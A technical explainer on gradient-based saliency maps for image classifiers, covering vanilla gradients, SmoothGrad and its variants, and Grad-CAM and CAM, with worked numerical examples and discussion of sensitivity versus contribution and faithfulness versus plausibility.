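# SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM Saliency Maps: What They Highlight and How Far People Can Rely on Them

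## Image classifiers, gradients and saliency maps

A saliency map is an image-shaped array of numbers showing how important each pixel or region of a picture is to a neural network's output. Software usually draws the array as a heatmap over the picture. A doctor might use one to see which part of a scan led to a suggested diagnosis, and a developer to work out why a classifier keeps making the same mistake. Researchers sometimes use "sensitivity map" and "attribution map" as synonyms for "saliency map", but not always.

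SmoothGrad (2017) and Grad-CAM (2016) are two widely used methods for making saliency maps. SmoothGrad averages the maps of many noisy copies of an image. Grad-CAM takes coarse grids of activations from deep in the network and weights them by their effect on the output. Both start from a gradient, which measures how fast an output changes as an input changes. Much of the disagreement over how far to trust these methods is about gradients.

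### From pixels to class scores

An image classifier takes a grid of numbers and outputs one number for each possible class. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has red, green and blue values at every pixel, so the classifier receives 150,528 numbers. Most experiments on SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM used convolutional networks, which process these numbers in a stack of layers.

A convolutional layer holds a set of filters, each a small block of weights that covers perhaps 3 by 3 pixels. Each filter slides across the image. At each position, the layer multiplies the weights by the values under them, adds up the products and a constant, and applies an activation function, usually the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. ReLU(x) = max(0, x), so an input of 1.5 stays 1.5 and an input of −2 becomes 0. Without ReLUs, a stack of convolutions would amount to one weighted sum of the pixels. The results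 for one filter form a grid, called its feature map, with high values wherever the image contains the pattern that the filter responds to. *CNN Explainer* (Wang, Turko and colleagues, 2020) describes early layers as picking out simple features such as edges, and later layers as picking out complex ones such as car headlights. Pooling layers in between shrink the grids, so the last feature maps are much coarser than the photograph.

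The final layer combines what is left into a class score S_c for each class c, also known as a logit. A function called softmax then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

P_c = exp(S_c) / Σ_k exp(S_k)

Suppose there are only two classes, and "cat" scores 2 while "dog" scores 0. The probability of "cat" is 88%. If the dog score drops to −1, the probability of "cat" rises to 95%, although the cat score has not changed. This is a good reason to explain the score rather than the probability. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) gave this reason in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* for using the unnormalised score when they generated synthetic images to show what a network had learned about a class. They used the same score for their saliency maps.

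### The gradient map

The derivative of a function is the amount its output moves per unit of a very small move in its input. A function of many inputs has one derivative for each, and the full list is the gradient. Arranged in the shape of the image, the gradient of a class score is the gradient map, often known as the "vanilla gradient":

M_c(x) = ∂S_c/∂x

Suppose a linear model scores a two-pixel image as S = 3a + b, where a and b are the pixel values. Raising a by 0.1 raises the score by 0.3, and raising b by 0.1 raises it by 0.1, so the gradient map is (3, 1). The map is the same for every image because the weights don't change. The gradient map of any linear model therefore describes the model and contains no information about the particular image.

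Real networks differ because of their ReLUs. For a given photograph, some ReLUs pass their input on and the rest output zero. As long as the same ReLUs stay active, the score of a typical ReLU network behaves like a weighted sum of pixels. A different photograph activates a different set of ReLUs, which changes the weights. Simonyan and colleagues describe this as a first-order Taylor approximation. Close to an image I₀, the score is S_c(I) ≈ wᵀI + b, where w is the gradient at I₀ and b is a constant. Backpropagation, which is also used to train networks, computes w in one backward pass by applying the chain rule layer by layer from the score to the pixels. Each ReLU passes the backward signal on only if its forward input was positive.

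A colour pixel has three derivatives, and Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest absolute value of the three. Because this drops the sign, a bright spot on the map may mark a pixel that would lower the score if it were made brighter. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) still found that absolute values gave clearer maps on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They suggested that the sign depends on context, since an image labelled "ball" produces negative gradients if the ball is dark on a bright background and positive ones if it is white on a dark background.

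Pixels with large gradients tend to lie on the object. Simonyan and colleagues showed this by entering their maps in the localization part of the 2013 ImageNet challenge. They gave the brightest and darkest parts of each map to a colour-segmentation algorithm, which found the rest of the object, and then drew a box around the result. Their error rate was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, and they had trained their network on class labels alone, without boxes. The segmentation step accounted for some of their result. A map can also mark where a dog is in a photograph without showing which parts made the network answer "dog".

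### Two meanings of "important"

The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a pixel with a large gradient as one that the network is "looking at". This phrase conflates two quantities that can rank the same pixels in opposite orders.

If a = 0.2 and b = 0.9 in the earlier example, S = 3a + b, the score is 1.5. By the gradient map, a is three times as important as b, because a small change in a moves the score three times as far. Yet a supplies only 0.6 of that 1.5, and b supplies 0.9. These amounts are the pixels' contributions to the score. The gradient instead measures sensitivity, which is how the score would change if a pixel changed slightly.

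Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) make the same point with an investment example in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*. A model predicts capital in ten years as 1.05 times one investment plus 10 times another. Someone deciding where to put the next dollar should compare the coefficients, which favor the second investment. But if they had already put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first would contribute $105,000 of the final capital and the second $10,000. Both comparisons are valid, but the coefficients measure sensitivity and the dollar amounts measure contribution. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) points out, for networks in geoscience, that the two also have different units. Sensitivity is measured in units of output per unit of input, and contribution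 in units of output.

Most people who ask why a network gave a label probably want to know how much each part of the image contributed to the score. Gradient maps and SmoothGrad instead show which small changes to the image would alter the score. In a regression example in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024), both methods gave every feature with a linear effect a relevance of about one, whatever the feature's value, and the paper judges them unsuitable for explaining individual effects on a prediction. That is a fair objection to using them to break down the score, but it doesn't apply to using them to study sensitivity, for instance in work on adversarial images, where tiny changes to the pixels cause a wrong answer.

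Measuring a pixel's contribution is also awkward because it requires a baseline, another value the pixel might have had. The common method of multiplying each pixel by its gradient uses zero as the baseline. Smilkov and colleagues observe that if zero also represents black, a map made this way can never highlight a black ball on a white background, even when the classifier recognises the ball correctly.

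When a score saturates, an input can contribute all of it and still have a gradient of zero. Let the score be S = min(x, 1), which rises with x until x reaches 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the score is 1. Setting x to zero would reduce the score to zero, so x contributes all of it. But changing x slightly, to 1.9 or 2.1, leaves the score the same, so the gradient is 0. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) use this example in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* and write the function as 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which shows that one ReLU is enough to produce the problem. A network's score may flatten in the same way when the evidence for a class is very strong, and the gradient map will then be dark over that evidence.

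Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline to the input and multiplies the average by the distance between them. For the function min(x, 1), with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second. The average is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1, which is the whole score. The result depends on the choice of baseline.

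### Why raw gradient maps look noisy

The gradient map of a photograph is usually a scatter of bright specks, denser around the object but with many elsewhere. Smilkov and colleagues show one for a gazelle and call its match with the regions a person would pick out "rough at best". They suggest that the map may be accurate, with pixels scattered across the image really being central to the model's decision. Alternatively, the specks may be an artefact of the method, because the derivative at a single point is a poor measure of importance.

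"SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise" supports the second reading with a small experiment. The researchers moved an image in tiny steps towards a copy with so little random noise added that the two looked identical to a person. The network classified every image along the way correctly, but the derivatives for a single pixel swung by amounts that were large even compared with the biggest entry in the gradient. Ordinary training does not force derivatives to vary smoothly, and in a ReLU network they jump whenever a ReLU switches on or off.

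Suppose the score is S = x + 0.01 sin(500x). Between x = 0 and x = 1 it climbs steadily from 0 to about 1, with a ripple too small to see on a graph. But its derivative, 1 + 5 cos(500x), swings between −4 and 6. Differentiation multiplies each ripple by its frequency, so the finest ripples dominate the gradient even when they barely affect the score. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025) contains a theorem that the gradient acts as a high-pass filter, which means it amplifies fine detail.

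Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019) tested the first reading directly in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* They used CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel pictures in ten classes, and replaced the top left corner of every training image with a 10-by-10 patch of random values. They then trained a convolutional network on the altered images. The patch carried no information about the label, and test accuracy hardly changed, but the gradient maps were still nonzero on the patch. They conclude that gradient maps can be untruthful, but warn that not all of the noise necessarily corresponds to irrelevant features.

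"Untruthful" seems too strong, because a nonzero gradient on the patch correctly indicates that changing the patch would change the score a little. The experiment does show that a pixel can have a gradient without being crucial to the decision. Their own explanation attributes the noise partly to the model, since ordinary networks do not filter out irrelevant features, which pass through the ReLUs and produce gradients. They also cite reports that networks trained to resist adversarial images have much cleaner gradient maps. The measure is the same and only the network differs, so at least some of the noise must come from the network. Both readings are probably partly right, but nobody has established the proportions. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still treats it as uncertain whether the noise encodes real features of a model or comes from the limits of the method.

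*Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) proposed Guided Backpropagation, an early way to get a cleaner picture. At each ReLU, ordinary backpropagation stops the backward signal where the forward input was negative. Guided Backpropagation also stops it where the backward signal itself is negative. The pictures are much sharper, but the result is no longer the gradient of anything in the network, and Springenberg and colleagues call it an "imputed version".

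### Faithfulness and plausibility

A sharper saliency map is easier to believe but not necessarily more accurate. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) wrote about language models, but their two terms also apply to images. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the way the model reached its output, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people.

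Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, recall a classifier that tells wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. A faithful map would highlight the snow and look wrong, while a map that highlighted the animal's face would look sensible but hide the fault. People who choose between methods by eye will tend to choose the second map, a bias that Ancona and colleagues also warn of. Plausible maps are also easy to make. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, ran an edge detector over photographs, without a classifier, and got pictures strikingly similar to some saliency maps.

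Most saliency maps cannot be checked against a correct map, because for most images none exists. A person can outline the dog in a photo, but the network may not have used the pixels inside that outline. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement and human labels can measure only plausibility, because anyone who already knew how the model reasoned would not need the explanation. Mathematics does not determine a correct map either, since the network gives one score for thousands of pixels and that score can be divided among them in infinitely many ways.

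It is also hard to check a map by deleting the pixels it highlights and watching the score. The score may fall because those pixels mattered, or because a photograph with holes in it is unlike anything in the training data. Sundararajan and colleagues reported that they could think of no empirical test that separated the effects of altering the image from those of a faulty model or a faulty method.

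Researchers can partly solve this problem by planting a feature whose relevance they already know, as Kim and colleagues did with an irrelevant patch. Such tests cover only the planted feature, in a network trained for the purpose. Jacovi and Goldberg also propose a less strict standard. They argue that any explanation simpler than the model loses information and will fail on some input, so a single counterexample proves little. They would judge how faithful a method is for a given model, task and kind of input.

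## How SmoothGrad works and what its average measures

If the specks on a gradient map come from fine ripples in the class score, then averaging many gradients from slightly different points should cancel most of them. SmoothGrad is a way of taking that average. Smilkov and colleagues give this procedure:

1. Draw a random number for every pixel value from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and add these numbers to the image.
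2. Compute the gradient map of the noisy image for the chosen class.
3. Do this n times, with fresh noise each time.
4. Average the n maps pixel by pixel.

As a formula, with M_c for the gradient map and g_k for the k-th batch of noise:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) Σ_k M_c(x + g_k)

SmoothGrad leaves the network unchanged but requires n backward passes instead of one. The same averaging works with other gradient methods. Smilkov and colleagues also tried it on Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation, and thought it made the results of both look more coherent.

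### Settings and the original evaluation

SmoothGrad has two settings, the noise level σ and the number of samples n. Smilkov and colleagues express σ as a share of the image's pixel range and recommend 10% to 20%. On the usual scale of 0 to 255, that is a standard deviation of about 25 to 51, which is visible as grain. They chose the range by eye to balance the sharpness of the map against keeping the structure of the picture, and note that the best level depends on the image. They saw little change in the maps beyond 50 samples.

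These numbers were still in use in October 2025, when *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* applied noise of 5% to 20% and averaged about 50 samples. But they came from one Inception v3 network trained on ImageNet, and they don't work for every network and dataset. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (2018), which used gradient maps to copy a model, tried SmoothGrad on CIFAR-10 with two common networks and found no noise level that gave a sharp map for either.

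Smilkov and colleagues saw derivatives fluctuate between two images that looked identical and differed only by noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the noise they recommend adding is ten to twenty times as strong. Their experiment is therefore good evidence for averaging over invisible changes, but weaker evidence for averaging over changes this large.

Smilkov and colleagues had no correct maps to compare against, so they judged the results by eye. In a random sample of 200 images, they found SmoothGrad consistently more coherent than the plain gradient map or Integrated Gradients. By "coherent" they meant that the highlights fell on the object and not on the background. The improvement was largest for objects on a uniform background, where Guided Backpropagation, otherwise the sharpest method, tended to fail. For images with two recognisable objects,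 such as a cat and a dog, they also subtracted one class's map from the other's, and SmoothGrad seemed to separate the two objects best.

This evidence measures how plausible the maps look to people, not how faithful they are to the model. Smilkov and colleagues acknowledged that the sharpening might have another cause, such as noise affecting some textures more than others.

### How display choices change the picture

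SmoothGrad produces an array of positive and negative numbers that software has to turn into colours. Smilkov and colleagues describe this step as surprisingly nuanced and say it has a large effect on the impression a map gives.

Absolute values of the gradients suit ImageNet, but the sign is worth keeping for MNIST, whose handwritten digits are always white on black, because a positive gradient there is evidence for the class.

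A few pixels usually have much larger gradients than the rest. If the brightest colour stands for the largest value, the map comes out almost entirely black. Smilkov and colleagues therefore cap the values at the 99th percentile, which makes the map legible. In a 224 by 224 pixel image, about 500 pixels then share the maximum brightness, so a reader cannot tell whether one of them has a far larger value than the others.

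Some software also multiplies the map by the image. The result looks simpler and sharper, but some of the sharpness may come from the image itself, because a black-and-white edge in the image can produce an edge in the product even if the gradients have none. Multiplication also shifts the map from measuring how sensitive the model's output is to each pixel towards measuring how much each pixel contributes to that output, relative to a baseline of zero.

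### Two scores worked by hand

Suppose a score has one input and a fast ripple, S(x) = x + 0.1 sin(100x). Its derivative is 1 + 10 cos(100x), which is 11 at x = 0. If we add noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to x, the cosine is positive about as often as it is negative and averages almost zero. SmoothGrad's expected value is then about 1, the slope of the underlying trend.

Whether 11 or 1 is the right slope depends on the size of the change. Moving x from 0 to 0.01 raises the score by 0.094, close to what a slope of 11 would give. Moving it from 0 to 0.5 raises the score by 0.47, close to what a slope of 1 would give. Someone studying adversarial changes too small to see may well want the slope of 11.

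Fifty samples are too few to estimate the true average of 1 accurately. The individual gradients range from −9 to 11 with a standard deviation of about 7, so the average of 50 has a standard error of about 1, as large as the true average. Reducing the error to 0.1 would take about 5,000 samples. This is hard to notice by looking at the maps, because the error falls only in proportion to the square root of the number of samples. Doubling the samples from 50 to 100 removes less than a third of the error, and two maps that look alike may both still be noisy.

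The saturated score S = min(x, 1) is flat at x = 1.2, so its gradient there is 0. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.2, about 16% of the noisy inputs fall below 1, where the gradient is 1. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over all the noisy inputs and gives about 0.16, so it reflects a nearby slope that the gradient at x = 1.2 misses.

*Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (Galinkin, 2022) lists saturation as one of two problems that SmoothGrad was meant to solve, but Smilkov and colleagues mention it as a problem that other methods, such as Integrated Gradients, try to address. The example suggests that SmoothGrad helps with saturation only near the point where the score flattens. At x = 2, with the same noise, fewer than one sample in a million falls below 1, and SmoothGrad is practically 0 again. The 0.16 also doesn't measure how much x contributed, since x supplies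 the whole score. The value depends on the noise level, and would be 0.02 with noise of 0.1 and 0.31 with noise of 0.4.

### The gradient of a blurred score

Both examples follow from one identity. Define the blurred score at x as the average score over noisy copies of x:

S_σ(x) = E[S(x + g)]

Here E stands for the average over all possible noise g. Moving x a little moves every noisy copy by the same amount, so the slope of the average equals the average of the slopes:

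∇S_σ(x) = E[∇S(x + g)]

SmoothGrad estimates the right-hand side. With enough samples, it gives the exact gradient map of the blurred score, not of the original score. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give the conditions: the score must be locally integrable and its gradient must not grow faster than a polynomial. ReLU networks meet them because their gradients take only finitely many values and a randomly perturbed input has zero probability of landing exactly on a kink.

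A second form needs no gradients at all. Write the blurred score as an integral, ∫ S(u) p(u − x) du, where p is the density of the noise. Now x appears only inside p, and the derivative of p(u − x) with respect to x is p(u − x)(u − x)/σ². Since u − x is the noise g, this gives:

∇S_σ(x) = E[g S(x + g)] / σ²

For each pixel, the formula multiplies the noise on that pixel by the score of the whole noisy image and averages the products. The result is positive if the score tends to be higher when the noise makes the pixel brighter. Someone who can query a network but can't access its weights could in principle compute a SmoothGrad map this way.

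In the ripple example, the blurred score is x plus a ripple smaller than a millionth, so its slope is 1. Blurring min(x, 1) rounds off its corner. At x = 1.2, the blurred score is 0.983 instead of 1 and still rises with a slope of 0.16.

A SmoothGrad map describes how the network behaves on average over noisy versions of an image. The image itself has almost no weight in that average, because the noise changes all the pixels at once and no noisy copy is close to the original. For example, a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each of them puts every copy at a distance of about 39 from the original, with hardly any variation.

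*NoiseGrad* (2021) reports that adding 10% to 20% noise to images is enough to push them across the network's decision boundary, with a significant drop in accuracy. Some of the gradients that SmoothGrad averages therefore come from images that the network would label as something else. The NoiseGrad method adds noise to the network's weights instead of the image, and chooses the amount by how much accuracy falls, aiming for a relative drop of about 5%. Checking the drop in accuracy seems sensible for SmoothGrad too, and it takes little compute.

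Smilkov and colleagues found that training a network on noisy images also made its maps less noisy, and that combining this training with SmoothGrad gave the most coherent maps. Because such a network was trained on noisy images, the average over noisy copies should be closer to its ordinary behaviour. But its map can't explain the decisions of the original network, which was trained without the noise.

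### SmoothGrad as a straight-line fit

LIME is a popular explanation method that alters an input many times, records the model's outputs and fits a simple model to the results. In *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021) proved that a variant called C-LIME has the same expected output as SmoothGrad. C-LIME adds Gaussian noise to the input and fits a linear model by least squares. The weight it gives each input feature is the covariance between that feature and the score, divided by σ², which is the second formula above.

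SmoothGrad's average can therefore be read as the slopes of the best linear approximation to the network over a cloud of noisy images. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) extends the idea to other methods, which fit linear models over different neighbourhoods or with different measures of error. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) counts at least eight methods in this family, including plain gradient maps and Integrated Gradients. Even the best linear approximation can fit poorly. Across the noisy inputs in the two worked examples, the best line accounts for only about 33% of the variation in the rippled score and 37% of the variation in min(x, 1), and a heatmap of the slopes doesn't show how well the line fits.

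Galinkin goes too far in taking the equivalence between SmoothGrad and C-LIME to suggest that whether a method alters inputs or computes gradients makes no difference on average. C-LIME leaves out ordinary LIME's weighting by distance, its preference for explanations with few features and its default step of sorting values into bins. The equivalence also holds only in expectation. Under Agarwal and colleagues' bounds, the number of samples needed grows with the logarithm of the number of inputs for SmoothGrad, but slightly faster than the number of inputs for C-LIME. A least-squares fit with 150,528 unknown weights needs at least that many noisy images to have a unique solution.

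They also proved that SmoothGrad is stable. If the gradient's size never exceeds G, moving the input by a distance d changes the expected map by at most Gd/(2σ). Raising the noise level σ therefore guarantees a steadier map but makes it less local. In their experiments on small networks, with 10 nodes per hidden layer and between 2 and 15 inputs, the two methods agreed after about 100 samples, as the theory predicted. They did not test image classifiers, so that sample count may not hold for photographs.

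### Does the average really smooth the gradient?

Seo, Choe and colleagues (2018), in *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative*, argued that it doesn't. They expanded SmoothGrad as a Taylor series. With one input, the series is:

SmoothGrad(x) ≈ S′(x) + (σ²/2) S‴(x) + (σ⁴/8) S⁗′(x) + …

When SmoothGrad's average is written as a Taylor series, the first term is the ordinary gradient and the rest are higher derivatives multiplied by powers of the noise level. Seo and colleagues found no term that represented smoothing, and concluded that SmoothGrad adds information about higher derivatives to an unsmoothed gradient.

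The algebra is right, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because the smoothing comes from the whole series rather than any single term. In the ripple example, the terms at x = 0 are 11, −125, 781, −3,255 and so on. They grow in size before shrinking, and the full series sums to 1, the same as the average. The sum of just the first few terms is far from 1.

The series also assumes that the score has many derivatives, an assumption the blurred-score identity does not require. The class score of a ReLU network consists of linear pieces joined at kinks, and on each piece every derivative after the first is zero. Taken literally, the series would make SmoothGrad equal to the plain gradient. For min(x, 1) at x = 1.2, that gradient is 0, but SmoothGrad gives 0.16. Seo and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that most modern networks are only piecewise differentiable, and appeal to results showing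 that networks can approximate smooth functions.

More recent theory treats SmoothGrad as a filter. Blurring multiplies a ripple sin(ωx) by exp(−ω²σ²/2), and taking the gradient multiplies its amplitude by ω. The combined factor, ω exp(−ω²σ²/2), peaks at ω = 1/σ and is small for slow trends and very fine detail. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* therefore describes gradient and noise together as a band-pass filter, while *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) describes methods that average over noise as low-pass filters. These descriptions are compatible because SmoothGrad favours a middle band of frequencies relative to the score but only removes fine detail relative to the plain gradient.

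Choosing σ therefore means choosing which scale of detail to show, and no theory so far identifies a correct scale. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* warns that different noise levels can give conflicting explanations of the same prediction in a version of SmoothGrad that squares the gradients. In *Rethinking the Principle of Gradient Smooth Methods in Model Explanation*, Zhou, Wang and Ma (2024) argue that setting σ by hand or by rule of thumb leaves some noise in the map, and they propose AdaptGrad, a method that adapts σ. The noise does not have to be bell-shaped, and *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024) derives four other smoothing kernels from the same mathematics.

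### Squares, variances and absolute values

Two variants keep SmoothGrad's noisy copies but combine their gradients differently. SmoothGrad-Squared squares each gradient before averaging. VarGrad takes the variance of the gradients across the noisy copies. Since a variance is the average of the squares minus the square of the average, the three quantities are linked:

SmoothGrad-Squared = VarGrad + (SmoothGrad)²

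A fourth version averages absolute values. Sarpong and Commey write SmoothGrad this way, and point out that the result is no longer the gradient of any blurred score, because positive and negative gradients can't cancel. The expected values for three simple scores show how far apart these versions can be:

| Score | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Average of absolute values | SmoothGrad-Squared | VarGrad |
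|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3a + b, for pixel a | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 0 |
| x + 0.1 sin(100x) at x = 0, noise 0.05 | 11 | 1 | 6.4 | 51 | 50 |
| min(x, 1) at x = 1.2, noise 0.2 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.13 |

VarGrad measures how unstable the gradient is, so it is zero for every linear model, however strongly the score depends on a pixel. Seo and colleagues proved more generally that VarGrad depends on higher derivatives and not on the gradient itself. Sarpong and Commey at one point describe VarGrad as an estimate of a smoothed model's gradient, which the linear case rules out.

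In the rippled example, SmoothGrad removes the ripple, whereas almost all of the SmoothGrad-Squared value comes from it. SmoothGrad-Squared thus gives high values to the fluctuating gradients that people adopted SmoothGrad to remove. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) observed that for many images the average gradient is small compared with the average square, so SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad maps look much alike. When they deleted the highlighted pixels and retrained a network, both variants did far better than plain SmoothGrad.

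The names of SmoothGrad variants also don't reliably identify their formulas. Hooker and colleagues report that the open-source SmoothGrad code squared the gradients by default, although the paper that introduced the method never mentions squaring. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) defines SmoothGrad-Squared as the square of the average, which would be 1 instead of 51 for the rippled score and would rank pixels in the same order as the absolute value of SmoothGrad. The sample size varies as well. Hooker and colleagues averaged 15 maps and credited that number to the original paper, where the visible improvement levels off at about 50. Comparing published SmoothGrad results therefore requires checking the formula as well as the noise level and the number of samples.

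## How Grad-CAM works and what its weighted sum measures

SmoothGrad works on the pixels of an image. Grad-CAM, short for Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping, works on feature maps deep inside the network, where a filter may respond to something like an ear or a wheel. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, give this procedure for an image and a class c:

1. Run the image through the network and keep the feature maps A_1, A_2, … of the last convolutional layer.
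2. Compute the gradient of the class score S_c with respect to every value in those maps.
3. Average the gradients of each map over all its positions. This gives one weight, α_k, for each map.
4. Multiply each map by its weight and add up the results.
5. Apply a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero.
6. Enlarge the resulting grid to the size of the image and draw it as a heatmap.

With Z for the number of positions in a feature map, steps 3 to 5 are:

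α_k = (1/Z) Σ_ij ∂S_c/∂A_k(i, j)

L_c = ReLU(Σ_k α_k A_k)

VGG-16, a network used in many of the early experiments, has 512 feature maps of 14 by 14 in its last convolutional layer, so step 3 reduces 100,352 gradients to 512 weights. Because the backward pass stops at that layer, a Grad-CAM map takes less computation than a single gradient map, while SmoothGrad needs about 50 gradient maps.

### A worked example

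Suppose the last layer has only two feature maps, each 2 by 2:

A_1 = [[4, 0], [0, 0]], with weight 0.5

A_2 = [[0, 0], [0, 2]], with weight 1

The weighted sum is 0.5 A_1 + 1 A_2 = [[2, 0], [0, 2]]. It has no negative values, so the ReLU does not change it. The first filter responds twice as strongly as the second, but the score is half as sensitive to it, so the two corners have equal values.

Grad-CAM multiplies the amount of a pattern by the score's sensitivity to that pattern, so it comes closer to measuring contribution than a gradient map or a SmoothGrad map does. The implied baseline is an activation of zero, which usually means that the pattern is absent. That seems a more natural baseline than a black pixel.

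Now add a third feature map, A_3 = [[0, 0], [3, 0]], with weight −1. The sum becomes [[2, 0], [−3, 2]], and the ReLU turns it back into [[2, 0], [0, 2]]. The strongest evidence in the image was in the bottom left corner and counted against the class, but on the finished map that corner looks the same as the top right, where no filter found anything. Selvaraju and colleagues also describe a variant that reverses the sign of the gradients before averaging, which in this example would highlight only the bottom left corner.

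### Why the last layer, and why the ReLU

Selvaraju and colleagues chose the last convolutional layer as a compromise. Later layers respond to more meaningful patterns, such as parts of objects, but the fully connected layers that follow the convolutions in many networks discard the spatial layout. The earlier the layer the researchers used in VGG-16 and AlexNet, the less accurately the maps located a cat. They attribute this to earlier filters covering less of the image and responding only to local features.

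"Grad-CAM: Visual Explanations from Deep Networks via Gradient-based Localization" justifies the ReLU as a way to keep only the features with a positive influence on the class, and says that negative regions probably belong to other objects. It describes the positive regions as pixels whose intensity should be increased to raise the class score. That is not quite right, because the weights apply to activations, not pixel values. Brightening a black cat might well lower the cat score, even if the map is positive all over the cat.

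The final ReLU makes Grad-CAM much better at locating objects. On ImageNet, Selvaraju and colleagues drew a box around the largest bright region of each Grad-CAM map and counted how often it missed the object. Removing the ReLU raised the error from 59.7% to 75.0%. Changing how the weights were calculated had little effect. Using the largest gradient in each feature map instead of the average gave an error of 60.0%, and using absolute gradients gave 58.2%, slightly better than the published method. The error rose to 84% when they changed the backward pass so that each ReLU inside the network passed back every positive signal and blocked every negative one, a rule borrowed from an older method called Deconvolution. These tests only measure how well a map finds the object, so an early-layer map that misses it could still accurately describe that layer.

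### When the map adds up to the score

Grad-CAM extends an older method called class activation mapping, or CAM, which works only on networks with a particular ending. These networks apply global average pooling, which replaces each feature map with its average, and then a linear layer with one weight w_k per map:

S_c = Σ_k w_k (1/Z) Σ_ij A_k(i, j)

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, swapped the order of the sums. Up to a constant factor, since they pooled by adding instead of averaging, this gives:

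S_c = (1/Z) Σ_ij Σ_k w_k A_k(i, j)

A CAM map consists of the value of the inner sum at each position. Together these values account for the whole score, apart from a constant that Zhou and colleagues set to zero.

Grad-CAM gives the same map for such a network. Raising any one value in feature map k by a small amount raises the map's average by 1/Z of that amount, which changes the score by w_k/Z times that amount. The gradient is therefore w_k/Z at every position, so averaging the gradients loses no information and gives α_k = w_k/Z. The factor 1/Z disappears when software rescales the map for display.

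In the example with two feature maps, Z is 4, so the weights α of 0.5 and 1 correspond to w values of 2 and 4. The maps' averages are 1 and 0.5, so the score is 2 × 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 4. The values in the Grad-CAM map also add up to 4, with each bright corner contributing half.

The ReLU breaks this equality whenever some positions are negative. With the third feature map included, the score falls to 1, but the finished map still adds up to 4. In *Grad-CAM: Why did you say that?*, a short version of the paper, Selvaraju, Das and colleagues (2016) state this exception when they call Grad-CAM a generalization of CAM "other than the ReLU".

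CAM needs a network that ends with average pooling and a linear layer, as ResNet and GoogLeNet do. Using it on VGG-16 or AlexNet requires replacing their last layers and retraining them. Selvaraju and colleagues report that these changes raised VGG-16's classification error on ImageNet from 30.4% to 33.4%. Grad-CAM needs no retraining, which is much of its appeal.

The formula can still be applied to VGG-16, but the guarantee no longer holds. Suppose a further layer limits the total in the two-map example to 3, so the score is 3 instead of 4. The saturation problem then occurs inside the network as well. Small changes to the feature maps no longer affect the score, so every gradient is zero and the Grad-CAM map is blank, even though the two corners still supply the entire score.

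Selvaraju and colleagues call α_k a "partial linearization" of the layers after the feature maps, meaning that Grad-CAM treats those layers as a weighted sum that is accurate only near the current activations. In VGG-16 the gradients also vary by position, and averaging them can highlight places the score did not depend on. A later method, HiResCAM, avoids this error by skipping the average. Grad-CAM therefore has a firmer mathematical basis for ResNet's last layer than for VGG-16.

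### From a 14-by-14 grid to a smooth overlay

For VGG-16, the Grad-CAM map has 196 numbers for an image of 50,176 pixels, so each number covers a square of 16 by 16 pixels. Software usually enlarges the grid by bilinear interpolation, which places each number at the centre of its square and blends neighbouring values. If one square has the value 0 and the next has 1, the overlay rises by 1/16 per pixel between their centres.

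The smooth slope comes from the interpolation, not from the network. For example, when the 2-by-2 map [[2, 0], [0, 2]] is enlarged to 224 by 224 pixels, the centre is equally far from all four values, so it gets their average, 1. The overlay then shows a warm band between the two bright corners, with half the maximum value at the centre, although the original grid contained only 0s and 2s.

A smooth outline can therefore seem to follow the edge of a tumour or an animal more closely than the grid allows. A 14-by-14 map can't show which of two marks inside the same square mattered, or whether a network used a cat's stripes or the fur between them. Selvaraju and colleagues acknowledge that their map locates the cat but doesn't show clearly why the network chose "tiger cat" in particular.

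A square's position also only roughly indicates which pixels affected its value. VGG-16's filter sizes and pooling steps mean that each value in the last convolutional layer can depend on a window of 196 by 196 pixels, about three-quarters of the image. Pixels near the middle of the window usually have more influence, but the overlay displays the whole value over the central 16 by 16. Even where Grad-CAM divides the score exactly, it does so among positions in the feature maps rather than among pixels.

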